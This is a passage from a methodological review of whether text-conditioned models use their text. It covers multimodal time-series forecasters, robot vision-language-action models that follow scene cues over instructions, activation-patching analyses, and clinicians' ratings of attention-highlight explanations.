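They consider the MM-TSFlib result free of the scaling problem because a weight of 0.1 shrinks the forecast by only about 10%. Zeroing the column raised the error by 1.52% (95% interval 1.21 to 1.85), close to the 1.87% increase from switching off both the column and the text (1.50 to 2.30). But the scaling problem still appears in individual domains. In Agriculture, with the FiLM backbone, zeroing the column raised the error by 1,109%, while switching off both raised it by 1.24%.

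A simpler run that kept the column and switched off only the text branch would have avoided the problem. If the whole gain remained, the column would be enough to explain it. Without that run, part of the gain could still come from a text branch that adds the same thing for every sentence. The column is much more likely to be the source, especially in TATS, but the evidence about where the gain comes from is weaker than the evidence that the wording doesn't matter.

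The column may also work better in tests than it could in practice, because the formula uses its entries for future time steps. If each entry is computed from all the values before its row, as the audit describes, the entry for the tenth step ahead uses nine values that a real forecaster wouldn't have yet. Sridhar and colleagues don't discuss this.

The audit found a fault in the TATS code that bears on the published claims. The code cut off the training signal to $\psi$, the small network that prepares the text, so $\psi$ kept its random starting values throughout training. The audit's results come from a repaired version in which $\psi$ could be trained, and the text still made no difference.

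### Three probes of AURORA

AURORA doesn't use the column, so its result needs another explanation. Sridhar and colleagues measured three quantities at the point where the ten distilled vectors enter the numerical part of the model and concluded that the text pathway is "trained but content-blind".

The gradient of the loss with respect to the ten vectors measures how much a small change in them would change the error. Its typical size was between 0.07 and 0.16, depending on the text. A value above zero shows that the forecast would change at least slightly if the vectors changed. Sridhar and colleagues take it as a sign that training had adjusted the pathway, but a network with random weights would usually have non-zero gradients too.

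Another is the entropy of the attention weights, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even:

$$\hat H=-\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k\log\alpha_k .$$

The audit averages this entropy over all queries and heads. The average was 0.975 or 0.976 for every text, including the one with the future values. The attention may be less even than that suggests, because an entropy of 0.975 can also mean that one vector gets 21.5% of the weight and the other nine get 8.7% each.

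A model with perfectly even attention weights could still use its text. If the ten value vectors are all 1 for one text and all 5 for another, an even average gives 1 for the first and 5 for the second, so the output depends entirely on the text even though the weights are the same. TeR-TSF, described earlier, averages its token vectors equally by design, and its forecast can still depend on which words occur. The even weights in AURORA show only that the model doesn't pick out particular vectors.

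The remaining probe, which comes closest to an intervention test, takes the squared difference between two forecasts from the same numbers, one made with the text and one without. With the original text, the squared difference averaged 0.041. Sridhar and colleagues call this negligible next to AURORA's average error of about 8.6. However, the Security domain accounts for most of that average error. In seven of the nine domains the error is below 0.9, and in Economy it is 0.033.

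AURORA draws random samples to make a forecast, so two forecasts differ a little even with the same input. The audit ran the probe once with the original data and once with the numeric column set to zero. AURORA never reads that column, so its input was identical both times, but the results were 0.041 and 0.028. The replacement texts gave values between 0.035 and 0.058. With this much noise, the probe can't show that one text affects the forecast more than another, or rule out a small effect.

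Switching off AURORA's text changed the error by exactly 0.00% in every domain, but the constant sentence raised the error in Economy by 4.70%. AURORA gives identical results when the seed and input are the same, so that 4.70% probably comes from the text and not from random sampling. If a different text can change the forecast, removing the text should change it too, so the off switch, which Sridhar and colleagues had to add themselves, may not have worked in these runs. The audit didn't reproduce a gain from AURORA's text, so there was no gain to trace, but it does show that swapping the text had almost no effect on accuracy in most domains.

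### How far the result reaches

The audit covers one benchmark and three systems with frozen text encoders. Its own measurements suggest that the encoders gave the forecasters little to work with. Sridhar and colleagues computed

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\cos(e_t,e_{t+1}),$$

where $e_t$ is the vector for the text in row $t$. The result was 0.008 for GPT-2 and 0.031 for BERT, so neighbouring rows had average cosine similarities of 0.992 and 0.969, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The original texts share a long standard preamble, which probably contributes. A trained layer could enlarge the small differences that remain, but it would have to find them among a few hundred or thousand examples.

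The null result doesn't show why a forecaster ignores its text. The text may contain nothing useful, the encoder may lose what is useful, or the forecaster may not have learned to use it.

The text with the future values was meant to show whether better text would help, since no text could be more informative. But frozen encoders split a number such as 12.4 into pieces, and the resulting vectors don't reliably reflect its size, so Sridhar and colleagues put little weight on this condition. They suggest a sentence such as "a sharp rise is expected" as a better test. The audit needed a positive control like this, a text that is known to be informative and that the encoder can represent. Without one, the audit can't show whether these systems would respond to better text.

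### Random words as prompts

Researchers had already found similar results for language models. In 2022, Webson and Pavlick gave models a few examples and a written instruction for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The models often learned just as fast from irrelevant or misleading instructions as from good ones.

Sun, Qian and Tsang (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models*, tested two forecasters built around language models, TimeLLM and CALF. TimeLLM uses a set of "text prototypes" to turn stretches of the series into vectors that resemble word vectors, then puts a written prompt in front of them. Sun and colleagues removed the prompt, the prototypes or both. With GPT-2 as the language model, the version with neither had the lowest squared error on three of seven datasets, including ETTh1, where its error was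 0.419, compared with 0.448 for the full model. With Llama 2, a larger model, a version with text was best on each of the four datasets tested. CALF did better without its text branch on four of seven datasets.

They also replaced parts of the prompt's vectors with random values. More randomness did not necessarily make the forecasts worse, and for GPT-2, replacing 10% of the prompt gave the best results.

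In an earlier study, Niu and colleagues found much the same with random prompts and concluded that a prompt helps because it adds trainable parameters, not because of its content. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *The Role of Textual Context in LLM-Based Time Series Forecasting*, Michaelsson and Nguyen (2026) point out that Niu and colleagues used only one fixed description per dataset, as the original UniCast does. Replacing such a description with random words removes little that could have helped with a particular forecast.

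### Correct and shuffled calendars

Michaelsson and Nguyen tested text that varies between forecasts. Their model uses the past 96 hours of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., to forecast hourly rentals for the next 48. It works much like TimeLLM and uses a frozen language model, Qwen2.5, with either 0.5 billion or 7 billion parameters. They trained each size with no text, with a fixed description of the dataset, with a description that also gave the dates, weekdays and hours of each forecast, and with those same descriptions assigned to the wrong forecasts.

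| Squared error | No text | Fixed description | Correct calendar | Shuffled calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.3720 | 0.3728 | 0.3661 | 0.3785 |
| Large model | 0.4333 | 0.4162 | 0.3562 | 0.4235 |

The large model's error was 16% lower with the correct calendar than with the shuffled one (p < 0.001). Both versions had the same design, number of trainable parameters and kind of text, so Niu and colleagues' explanation doesn't account for the difference. A model whose output didn't depend on the content of the text could not have gained from the correct pairing, so this result is good evidence for claim 2. For the small model, the difference was 3% and could be chance (p = 0.065).

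The size of the benefit depends on the comparison. Without text, the large model did worse than the small one, so the text partly made up for that weakness. The large model's best result was only 4% better than the small model's result without text, and it was not significantly better than that of PatchTST, a much smaller forecaster that uses only numbers (0.3805, p = 0.115).

The thesis also tests forecasts on holidays and other special dates, which is close to the control-room problem. The calendar text gives the date but doesn't say whether it is a holiday, so the language model would have to know that from its training. On forecasts that included one of seven special dates, the large model's error was 18.4% lower than PatchTST's (p = 0.043), and on the rest it was 3.7% lower. Michaelsson and Nguyen suggest that the language model contributes knowledge about such dates.

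The results for individual dates only partly support this. The error was 42% lower around Christmas Day but 21% higher around Columbus Day, also a public holiday. The largest improvement, 59%, was around 11 September, which is not a public holiday. Seven dates are also very few, even though they yield 450 overlapping forecasts. Because PatchTST is a different kind of model, the comparison with it doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Comparing the correct and shuffled calendars on the same seven dates would isolate that effect.

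The experiment uses one dataset, one family of language models and one training run per version. As Michaelsson and Nguyen argue, the gap between the correct and shuffled calendars is large enough that another seed would probably not remove it. The smaller differences are less certain.

### Text that adds something new

The bike calendar gives the model information it can't easily get from four days of rentals, such as whether tomorrow is a Saturday. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, found that adding such information is one of the conditions under which text helps. They compared forecasters with and without text on 14 datasets, eight of them from Time-MMD. Models that use only numbers had the lowest squared error on six datasets, models that combine a forecasting network with a text encoder on another six, and language models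 that received everything as a written prompt on the remaining two.

Zhang and colleagues report that text helped most when the text model was capable, the numerical model was weak, the two were combined in a suitable way, training data was plentiful, and the text added information to the series. A larger gain with a weak numerical model is weak evidence that a model uses its text, because any reasonable second forecast tends to help a weak model more than a strong one. In the TATS audit, the gain from the off switch also varied with the backbone, from 1.2% to 15.0%, although the wording of the text had no effect.

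Their best evidence comes from artificial series in which they controlled what the text added. In one set, the trend changes exactly where the forecast begins, and only the text gives the new direction. In the other, the trend changes before the forecast begins, so the text repeats information already in the numbers. They built similar pairs for seasonal patterns and sudden spikes.

| Squared error | Only the text has the information: without text | With text | The numbers show it too: without text | With text |
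|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.811 | 0.477 | 0.449 | 0.428 |
| Seasonality | 0.299 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Spikes | 3.851 | 3.267 | 5.798 | 5.714 |

Comparing forecasts with and without the text is much more informative in this setting. If some series turn up and others turn down, a model that adds the same correction for every text can't predict both. The large gain for trend and seasonality therefore suggests that the text's content improved the forecasts.

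On real datasets, Zhang and colleagues replaced the text with descriptions that varied in how explicitly they revealed the future. Forecast error rose as the descriptions became vaguer. It was highest when a language model described only the past numbers, the kind of text the later version of UniCast uses.

Two other papers tested whether the content of the text mattered and found that it did. *Fidel-TS* (2025) presents a benchmark and tests a forecaster called FIATS, which receives text about the period it has to predict, such as scheduled weather descriptions for a solar plant. Replacing the text with random strings or removing it made the forecasts significantly worse. On the same benchmark, GPT4MTS, which gets text only about the past, did worse than the best model without text. Some of FIATS's loss of accuracy with random strings could come from how unusual the strings are. *TAC-Time*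 (2026) avoids that problem by reassigning real texts to the wrong time steps, which consistently made its forecasts less accurate.

The weather reports that TGForecaster uses, discussed in the first section, also describe the days to be forecast. Time-MMD's text mostly comes from reports on past events, which may be one reason it was so easy to replace.

### Tasks that can't be solved without the text

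Researchers can write forecasting tasks that require the text, as Williams and colleagues did in a benchmark called Context is Key. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) describes it as 71 hand-designed tasks from seven domains that no model can forecast accurately from the numbers alone. The score compares the full range of values that a model predicts as likely with what happened, and takes account of any limits stated in the text, such as that a value can't be negative. It also gives priority to the part of the forecast that the text affects, so an effect on one afternoon doesn't disappear among hundreds of ordinary hours, as it can in a plain average.

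Researchers mostly use the benchmark to test general language models that receive the numbers and the text in one prompt. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* tests several ways of prompting them, with models from 0.5 billion parameters up to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such models can use text more flexibly than a frozen BERT with a small layer on top, but they aren't necessarily better forecasters. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the best language model had an average squared error of 0.749 on the 14 datasets, compared with 0.466 for Chronos, a forecasting model that used only the numbers. That study tested language models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5, which are now about two years old, so the gap may have changed.

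*Dr-CiK* (2026) extends this kind of test to forecasters that have to find the relevant text themselves. On 225 tasks, being given the right text directly substantially improved the forecasts of a Gemini model and of MoiraiAgent, a system that uses the same Gemini model. Text gathered by an AI research agent gave a smaller improvement. AURORA's forecasts hardly changed with the text.

Other forecasters improved with the same text, so it contained useful information, but AURORA still made little use of it. This comparison provides the positive control that the Time-MMD audit lacked, and it suggests that uninformative reports are unlikely to be the only reason for AURORA's result on Time-MMD. Uninformative reports could still fully explain the results for TATS and MM-TSFlib until someone tests those models on text known to matter.

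## Robot models tested with changed instructions

A forecaster that ignores its text can still forecast well, so noticing the problem takes careful comparisons. A robot's mistakes are easier to see, such as when the instruction names the left cup and the arm picks up the middle one.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) predict a robot's next movements from camera images and a written instruction. Most are built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on pictures and text, which turns the images and the words into vectors. An action module uses these vectors to produce a short sequence of movements. The robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats with new camera images. Developers usually fine-tune the model on recorded demonstrations of the tasks they want it to do. Two well-known examples are Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T.

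### Scenes that give the task away

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model without showing it any instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with instructions. With 50 trials per task, a gap that small could be due to chance.

The model could do without instructions because each scene nearly always went with one task. Lian and colleagues express this with an inequality from information theory:

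$$I(\ell;a\mid v)\le H(\ell\mid v).$$

The left side measures how much information the instruction $\ell$ and the action $a$ share once the scene $v$ is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the scene. If the scene fully determines the instruction, both sides are zero. The best action is then the same with or without the instruction, so a high score doesn't show whether the model used it.

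Lian and colleagues repeated their comparison on LIBERO, another simulated benchmark. In its Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, while in the other three suites the scene is mostly enough to identify the task. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They took π0.5, which had been trained with instructions, and removed the text only at test time.

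| Success on LIBERO (%) | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lian and colleagues: trained with instructions | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 |
| Lian and colleagues: trained without | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
| Fang and colleagues: π0.5 with instructions | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| Fang and colleagues: π0.5, text removed at test | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |

On Goal, a model that can't read has to guess among ten tasks, and both models without text scored about 10%.

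The experiment by Lian and colleagues shows that a model can do without language, but it does not establish their conclusion that models trained on such data learn to ignore it. In the Object suite, a model using only images scored 99.6%, yet π0.5 lost more than 40 points without its text, so it was not simply ignoring the instruction. The size of that loss is uncertain. With an empty instruction in the same suite, Fang and colleagues measured 56.6%, while Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, measured 31.6%. An empty instruction is also unfamiliar input for a model that has always been given instructions with text, so the loss may have little to do with what the words say. Testing whether the meaning matters requires replacing the instruction with different words, as in the audit that swapped the forecasters' texts.

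### Asking for another task in the same scene

Fang and colleagues wrote 50 new tasks for LIBERO scenes. All were feasible, but the models had seen few or no demonstrations of them in those scenes. Some required the robot to pick up an object that had only been in the background during training. Each model attempted each task 50 times. The team recorded whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction and whether the robot completed the task. They also recorded both outcomes for the task the model had originally learned in that scene.

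| Share of trials (%) | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

The last two columns make this a better test than a success rate alone, because a robot can interpret an instruction correctly and still fail to carry it out. π0.5 completed the old task more than four times as often as the one in the instruction. When the team removed the old task's object from the scenes of one suite, π0.5's success with the same instructions rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The arm was therefore physically capable of many of the new tasks. The higher rate isn't evidence that the model used the instructions better, because the scene had one fewer wrong object to grasp.

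The problem also occurred on a physical robot. The team placed three identical white cups in a row and fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one demonstration for each of the others. When instructed to pick up the left cup, the robot went for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials, and when instructed to pick up the right cup, it did so in 7 of 10.

### Strengthening the effect of the words

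Fang and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the trained model unchanged. At each step, the software computes one action with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$a=a_{\text{without}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}).$$

Suppose the model would move the gripper 10 mm to the right without an instruction and 6 mm to the right with the instruction "pick up the left cup". The instruction shifts the movement 4 mm to the left. With $\omega=1.5$, the value used for π0.5, the shift grows to 6 mm, so the gripper moves 4 mm to the right. With $\omega=3$, it would move 2 mm to the left. If the instruction made no difference to the action, changing $\omega$ would have no effect.

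This raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 40.5%. The gain suggests the instruction was already shifting the robot's movement in a useful direction, but too weakly, although some of the gain could come from steering away from the familiar object. A version that gets the no-instruction action from a separate model, trained only on images, reached 46.3%. It cut completions of the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%, but raised completions of the new task only from 13.2% to 21.7%. In many trials, the robot stopped doing the old task but did not complete the new one.

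Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, changed the training data instead. They used a vision-language model to propose other instructions that the robot in an existing recording could have followed from the same point. If the robot went straight down a walkway, an alternative might be to turn right at the orange table. A simpler model, trained on short commands such as "turn right", supplies the matching movements. The same image then appears in training with several instructions, each with its own correct action, so the image alone no longer determines what to do.

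The researchers tested navigation with 27 instructions in three real environments. The model trained on the extra data did 27% better than one trained without it, which presumably means percentage points, because they also report that the success rate roughly doubled. Success also doubled on robot arm tasks when other objects were present, but the two models performed similarly without these distractors. This would be expected if the gain came from following instructions, because an instruction adds nothing when there is only one plausible target. Eleven judges rated only about 70% of the new alternative instructions as accurate.

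Lian and colleagues changed the training objective to reward actions that carry information about the instruction beyond what the scene reveals. Success on RoboCasa rose from 47.8% to 52.6%, but a model without any instructions scores almost as well as the original there, so this benchmark can hardly show better instruction following. In a more relevant test, a physical robot trained on four vegetables in the same scene succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the original design. Success also depends on a clean grasp, so counting how often the robot chose the wrong vegetable would be more informative.

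### Finding where the words take effect

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 that react when an instruction changes. They randomly drew 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks. They kept the images and altered the instruction in five ways:

- a synonym, such as "cup" for "mug"
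- a broader term, such as "drinking vessel" for "mug"
- the opposite direction, such as "right plate" for "left plate"
- an object that isn't in the scene, such as "trombone" for "mug"
- no text at all.

Wulff and Cangelosi also needed to measure how the output changes. Both models produce movements by gradually turning random noise $x_0$ into an action sequence. During training, the models receive a mixture of noise and a demonstrated sequence $x_1$ and predict the difference $x_1-x_0$. Wulff and Cangelosi use the squared error of this prediction, $\mathcal M$, as their measure. When they change the instruction, they still compute the error against the demonstration for the original instruction.

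They used two patching methods. The more exact one, activation patching, copies part of one run into another:

1. Run the model with the original instruction and save the output of each layer.
2. Run it with the altered instruction and record the error.
3. Repeat the altered run, but replace the output of one layer with the saved version, and record the error again.

The effect of layer $l$ is the difference between the two errors,

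$$\mathcal M\bigl(a_l\leftarrow a_l^{\text{original}}\bigr)-\mathcal M\bigl(a_l^{\text{altered}}\bigr).$$

Suppose the error is 1.0 with the original instruction and 1.6 with the altered one. If restoring layer 3 lowers the error to 1.1, the effect is −0.5, so most of the change in the output depends on information that passes through layer 3. Unlike an attention map, this test measures an effect on the output.

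Activation patching needs another run for every layer and position, which becomes expensive over thousands of samples. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes gradients:

$$\bigl(a_l^{\text{original}}-a_l^{\text{altered}}\bigr)^{\top}\nabla_{a_l^{\text{altered}}}\mathcal M .$$

Multiplying the gradient by the full difference between the runs assumes that the error changes at a constant rate between them, so the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, the error might be 4 whenever some activation is above 2, and fall steeply below that. If the activation is 3 in the altered run and 1 in the original run, where the error is 0, the true effect of restoring it is −4. But the curve is flat at 3, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero.

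Wulff and Cangelosi ran attribution patching, which takes less compute, on all layers and checked selected layers with activation patching. The two methods agreed closely for GR00T, with a correlation of 0.946, but showed no detectable agreement for π0.5, with a correlation of 0.089. In the worst cases, they disagreed on the direction of the effect. In four layers, attribution patching estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while activation patching found effects between about −0.05 and −0.35. This casts doubt on fine distinctions for π0.5 that are based on attribution patching, such as a slightly stronger reaction to changed verbs than to changed nouns.

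### What the two models reacted to

Both models reacted strongly to missing instructions and especially to reversed directions. They reacted much less to synonyms, broader terms and absent objects. In GR00T, most of the effect was in the early layers, with a repeating pattern that roughly matches the layers where language enters the action module. In π0.5, the effect was spread over the earliest layers and some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi treat the link between these patterns and the models' designs as a hypothesis because the models differ in many other ways.

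The team could reverse directions only in samples that contained a direction word, so it left the others out of that test. The direction and synonym tests therefore used different mixes of tasks, which could explain some of why reversing directions had a stronger effect than substituting synonyms.

The sign of the effects is also hard to interpret. By the formula, an effect is negative when restoring the original activations brings the prediction closer to the demonstration. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that negative values in late layers may arise because the altered instruction brought the prediction closer, but by the formula that would make the effect positive. The size of an effect is therefore safer to use than its sign.

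They also measured how much each layer's representations changed, using a score that compares which inputs a layer treats as similar. In GR00T, reversing the directions in an instruction had some of the largest effects on the output but changed the representations comparatively little. The size of a change in the representations therefore seems to be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

Replacing "mug" with "cup" had little effect on GR00T, but replacing it with "trombone" had almost the same effect. A model that understood nouns should react very differently to these two changes, because only "cup" calls for the same action as "mug". A simpler explanation is that the noun is often redundant in these scenes. The samples come from LIBERO's Long suite, where π0.5 succeeds 71.6% of the time with no instruction.

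### Responding to an instruction and following it

Strong reactions are harder to interpret than weak ones. Suppose the demonstration puts a mug on the left plate and the altered instruction says "right plate". A model that understands the instruction will move to the right, so its prediction will differ from the demonstration and the error will rise. The error will also rise if the model reacts to the new word by dropping the mug. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that their tests can show that the words affect the action, and in which layers, but not that the model has understood them correctly. The sheep model had the same problem, because its concepts affected the prediction even though they were misnamed. Patching can support claim 2, that the output depends on what the text says, but claim 4, that the model uses words in their proper sense, needs a test with a known right answer.

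They propose letting the robot act on the altered instruction and watching what it does, or comparing its prediction with the action that the new instruction requires. Grant and colleagues had already tried negation. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 with the ordinary instruction. A simple classifier distinguished the two kinds of instruction with over 99% accuracy from the internal activations of each language model they tested. The information was present inside π0.5 but did not stop the movement. Thirty trials with an unusual kind of instruction is a small test, but the result is clear.

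Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested more broadly whether a robot model responds correctly. They changed the scene or the instruction in 381 trials with π0.5 and classified what the robot did. In 69% of trials it followed a familiar behaviour from training, in 27% it followed the changed requirement at least approximately, and in 4% it made no coherent movement. A second person independently labelled 117 of the trials and mostly agreed on which behaviours were familiar (κ = 0.78). The 69% depends on which changes were chosen, and it rises to 87% after excluding two kinds of change for which the familiar behaviour could still be correct.

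In 15% of all trials, the robot carried out another task it had been trained on, neither the original one nor the one requested. This happened often in the Goal suite, where all tasks share a scene, so the new words must have triggered the switch. The model's output therefore depended on the content of the instruction but still led to the wrong task. A test that measures only whether the output changes would have counted these trials as successes.

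Chen and colleagues also found this link inside the model. They kept the image fixed and replaced the internal state that π0.5's action module reads with the state produced by another task's instruction. The predicted movement shifted more towards that task's demonstrations than towards those of the remaining tasks (average cosine similarity 0.44 against 0.18). Because the target task is known, this form of activation patching shows the direction of the influence as well as its presence.

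Their remedy resembles CAST but varies the scene instead of the instruction, so the same words require different movements. In trials where objects had swapped places, average success rose from 36% to 59%. The model improved only on distinctions that the new data contained. In one set of tasks, the added demonstrations varied the objects' positions, but every instruction named a bowl. When the instruction gave a new destination, the retrained model wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials, compared with 29 of 30 for the original model. When the instruction named a different object, both models still picked up the bowl.

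## Clinicians rate attention highlights

Few papers test claim 5, that experts find the display sensible or helpful. Two studies of medical text and one of medical images showed clinicians attention maps, and the maps did badly in all three. These results count against claim 5 for these systems, but they don't settle claim 3, because the clinicians couldn't check which words or pixels the models had used.

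### Five experts with 200 abstracts each

For *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) worked with Epistemonikos, a non-profit platform for evidence-based medicine that many physicians use. They trained three transformers on about 400,000 documents to sort research articles by study design, such as systematic review or randomised trial. They chose the most accurate model, XLNet, which reached an average F1 of 0.97.

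A browser extension then showed experts an abstract, the model's predicted category and its probability. To highlight words, the team averaged the attention weights of XLNet's last layer over its heads. Using only the last layer can mislead because layers mix information between words, and averaging can mislead because heads differ in importance. The paper doesn't specify which token's attention the weights describe. The extension displayed the weights as a darker background, darker text or a bar under each word. A fourth condition showed the text without highlights.

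Five medical experts from different specialties each classified 200 abstracts. After each abstract, they rated how helpful the highlighted words and the predicted probability had been, on a scale from 1 to 5. Carvallo and colleagues report average ratings between 1.57 and 2.58 for the highlights. The probability averaged above 4 for every type of article and every display style, including plain text.

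These are ratings of perceived helpfulness, and the effect of the display style shows how far that is from faithfulness. For systematic reviews, background shading averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75. Both styles draw the same weights from the same model, so neither can be more faithful than the other. The difference of 0.83 must come from something else, such as how easy the text was to read. (The usual advice in visualisation favours bars, because people judge lengths more precisely than shades.)

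Experts may also have given low ratings because the highlights added little, regardless of where they fell. The screen already showed the predicted category, and the model was rarely wrong. Experts could trust the prediction or look for the study design in the abstract themselves. A stated probability is more useful because it helps them decide when to accept the prediction without checking the abstract.

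The study also doesn't show whether highlights made the experts more accurate or faster. The experts chose a category for every abstract, so the team could have compared their accuracy with and without highlights, but the paper reports only their ratings and their answers to the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire.

| Average score (0–100) | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration | Self-rated performance |
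|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 46.1 | 49.7 | 27.8 | 61.6 |
| Background shading | 37.2 | 42.4 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| Darker text | 49.1 | 54.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| Bars | 48.5 | 56.5 | 49.4 | 59.1 |

Carvallo and colleagues conclude that background shading balances interpretability and effort well. But most of the standard deviations are between 15 and 30 points. If each expert filled in the questionnaire once per style, a typical average in the table has a standard error of about 11 points, which is larger than the 9-point difference in mental demand between plain text and background shading. The high frustration scores for bars are more convincing because bars also got low ratings in every article category.

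### How much 1,000 ratings are worth

Five experts, each given 200 abstracts, produce 1,000 records in total, though presumably fewer highlight ratings, since plain text has no highlights to rate. But ratings from the same expert resemble each other, because a strict rater may seldom go above 2 and a generous one may seldom go below 3.

Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between raters. If $R$ raters give $m$ ratings each, and single ratings have variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the overall mean is

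$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{Rm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the clustering inflates the variance. With $m=200$ and $\rho=0.1$ it is

$$1+199\times 0.1=20.9,$$

so the 1,000 ratings fix the overall mean about as precisely as 48 independent ones would.

The paper doesn't report $\rho$, so 0.1 is an assumption, but a mild one. With a typical standard deviation of 1.15 for these ratings, $\rho=0.1$ means that the experts' personal averages have a standard deviation of only 0.36 points. With $\rho=0.3$, the effective number of ratings would fall to 16. Adding more abstracts would hardly help, because the effective number approaches $R/\rho$ as $m$ grows, so five raters with $\rho=0.1$ can never provide more than 50.

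For 1,000 independent ratings, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.07 points. Accounting for the design effect and for having only five raters increases it to about 0.46. An overall mean of 2.1, for example, would then be compatible with a true value from about 1.6 to 2.6. That whole range is below the midpoint of the scale, so the ratings still support the finding that experts like these rated the highlights poorly, though they don't establish an exact score.

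The factor of 20.9 applies to the overall mean, not to comparisons between styles. If every expert used every style equally often, a strict rater would lower the scores of shading and bars alike, so the strictness would cancel out of the difference. Personal taste would not cancel out. An expert who dislikes bars might give them fifty low ratings, all reflecting one person's dislike. Even if all five experts preferred shading to bars, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.0625, the probability that five coin tosses all come out the same.

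Carvallo and colleagues analysed the ratings with a two-way analysis of variance, with article type and display style as the factors, and they mention no term for the rater. A mixed-effects model would include one:

$$y=\mu+\beta_{s}+a_r+b_{rs}+\varepsilon .$$

Here $\beta_s$ is the effect of style $s$, $a_r$ is how generous rater $r$ is in general, and $b_{rs}$ is that rater's personal liking for the style. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this family, with a random term for each forecast, to analyze repeated judgments of the same electricity forecasts.

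The comparison of styles is also uncertain because the paper doesn't specify whether the averages include ratings from a second phase, in which the experts could pick their favourite style or switch the highlights off. If they do, experts who like shading supplied more of its ratings, which would raise its score. Still, the study ran a significance test, though a flawed one, and many such studies run none. *Evaluation of explainable AI by medical experts*, a survey of the field, found such tests worryingly scarce and attributes overly optimistic conclusions to their absence.

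### Rationales from a model that made no prediction

Hou and Wang (2025) set attention against other kinds of explanation. Their model reads the note that staff write when a patient enters intensive care, and predicts whether the patient will die in hospital. They surveyed 32 practising clinicians, 25 of them nurses, about four ways to explain a prediction:

- highlights based on attention
- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to imitate the real one around a single case
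- a similar patient from the records
- a written rationale from GPT-4.

Fifteen clinicians ranked the rationale first, 12 ranked LIME first and nobody chose attention. Twenty-one complained that highlights fell on irrelevant text.

The rationales' 15 to 12 lead over LIME could easily be chance. If the 27 people who chose one of the two had tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur 70% of the time. Chance is much less likely to explain why none of the 32 people chose attention. If all four methods were equally attractive, the probability of that would be $0.75^{32}$, or about 0.0001.

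GPT-4 wrote the explanations clinicians liked best, but a different model made the predictions, and GPT-4 had no access to that model's weights or activations. Suppose two models both give a patient a high risk of death, one based on the mention of kidney failure and the other based on a template the hospital uses for its sickest patients. GPT-4 could write the same sensible paragraph about kidney failure for both. It would be right about the first model by luck and wrong about the second, and a clinician couldn't tell the two cases apart by reading it. A newer language model would probably write a better paragraph, but it still wouldn't have access to the predicting model's weights or activations.

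LIME depends on the model it explains. It removes words from the note at random, records how the prediction changes and fits a linear model to the results, which makes it a rough intervention test. The ranking can't show that the 12 clinicians noticed this difference between LIME and attention, because LIME may simply have picked out more familiar clinical terms.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a similar preference in a study on spotting fake reviews. Participants frequently dismissed highlighted words as confusing or arbitrary, while one called the language explanations "straightforward, human-like and easy to digest". The researchers attribute this to highlights pointing to words without explaining why they matter. That is a fair criticism, but a written reason is harder to check. Researchers can check a highlight by deleting the word and running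 the model again, whereas a paragraph about how kidney failure worsens a patient's outlook may be medically correct regardless of how the model made its prediction.

### One example per method

The ranking describes the methods at their best, because Hou and Wang screened out examples with obvious errors. This makes sense for comparing formats, since one absurd example could sharply lower a method's rank. But a language model can get a patient's history wrong in its rationale, and on a ward nobody would remove that rationale before a nurse reads it.

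Each method had only one example, and the examples came from a sample of four patients. Hou and Wang randomised the order of the methods, but they don't report rotating the patients among them. If attention was always shown with the same patient, all 32 clinicians judged the same map, and attention may have failed partly because that patient's note was awkward. Randomising the order doesn't solve this problem, because it changes only when clinicians see the map.

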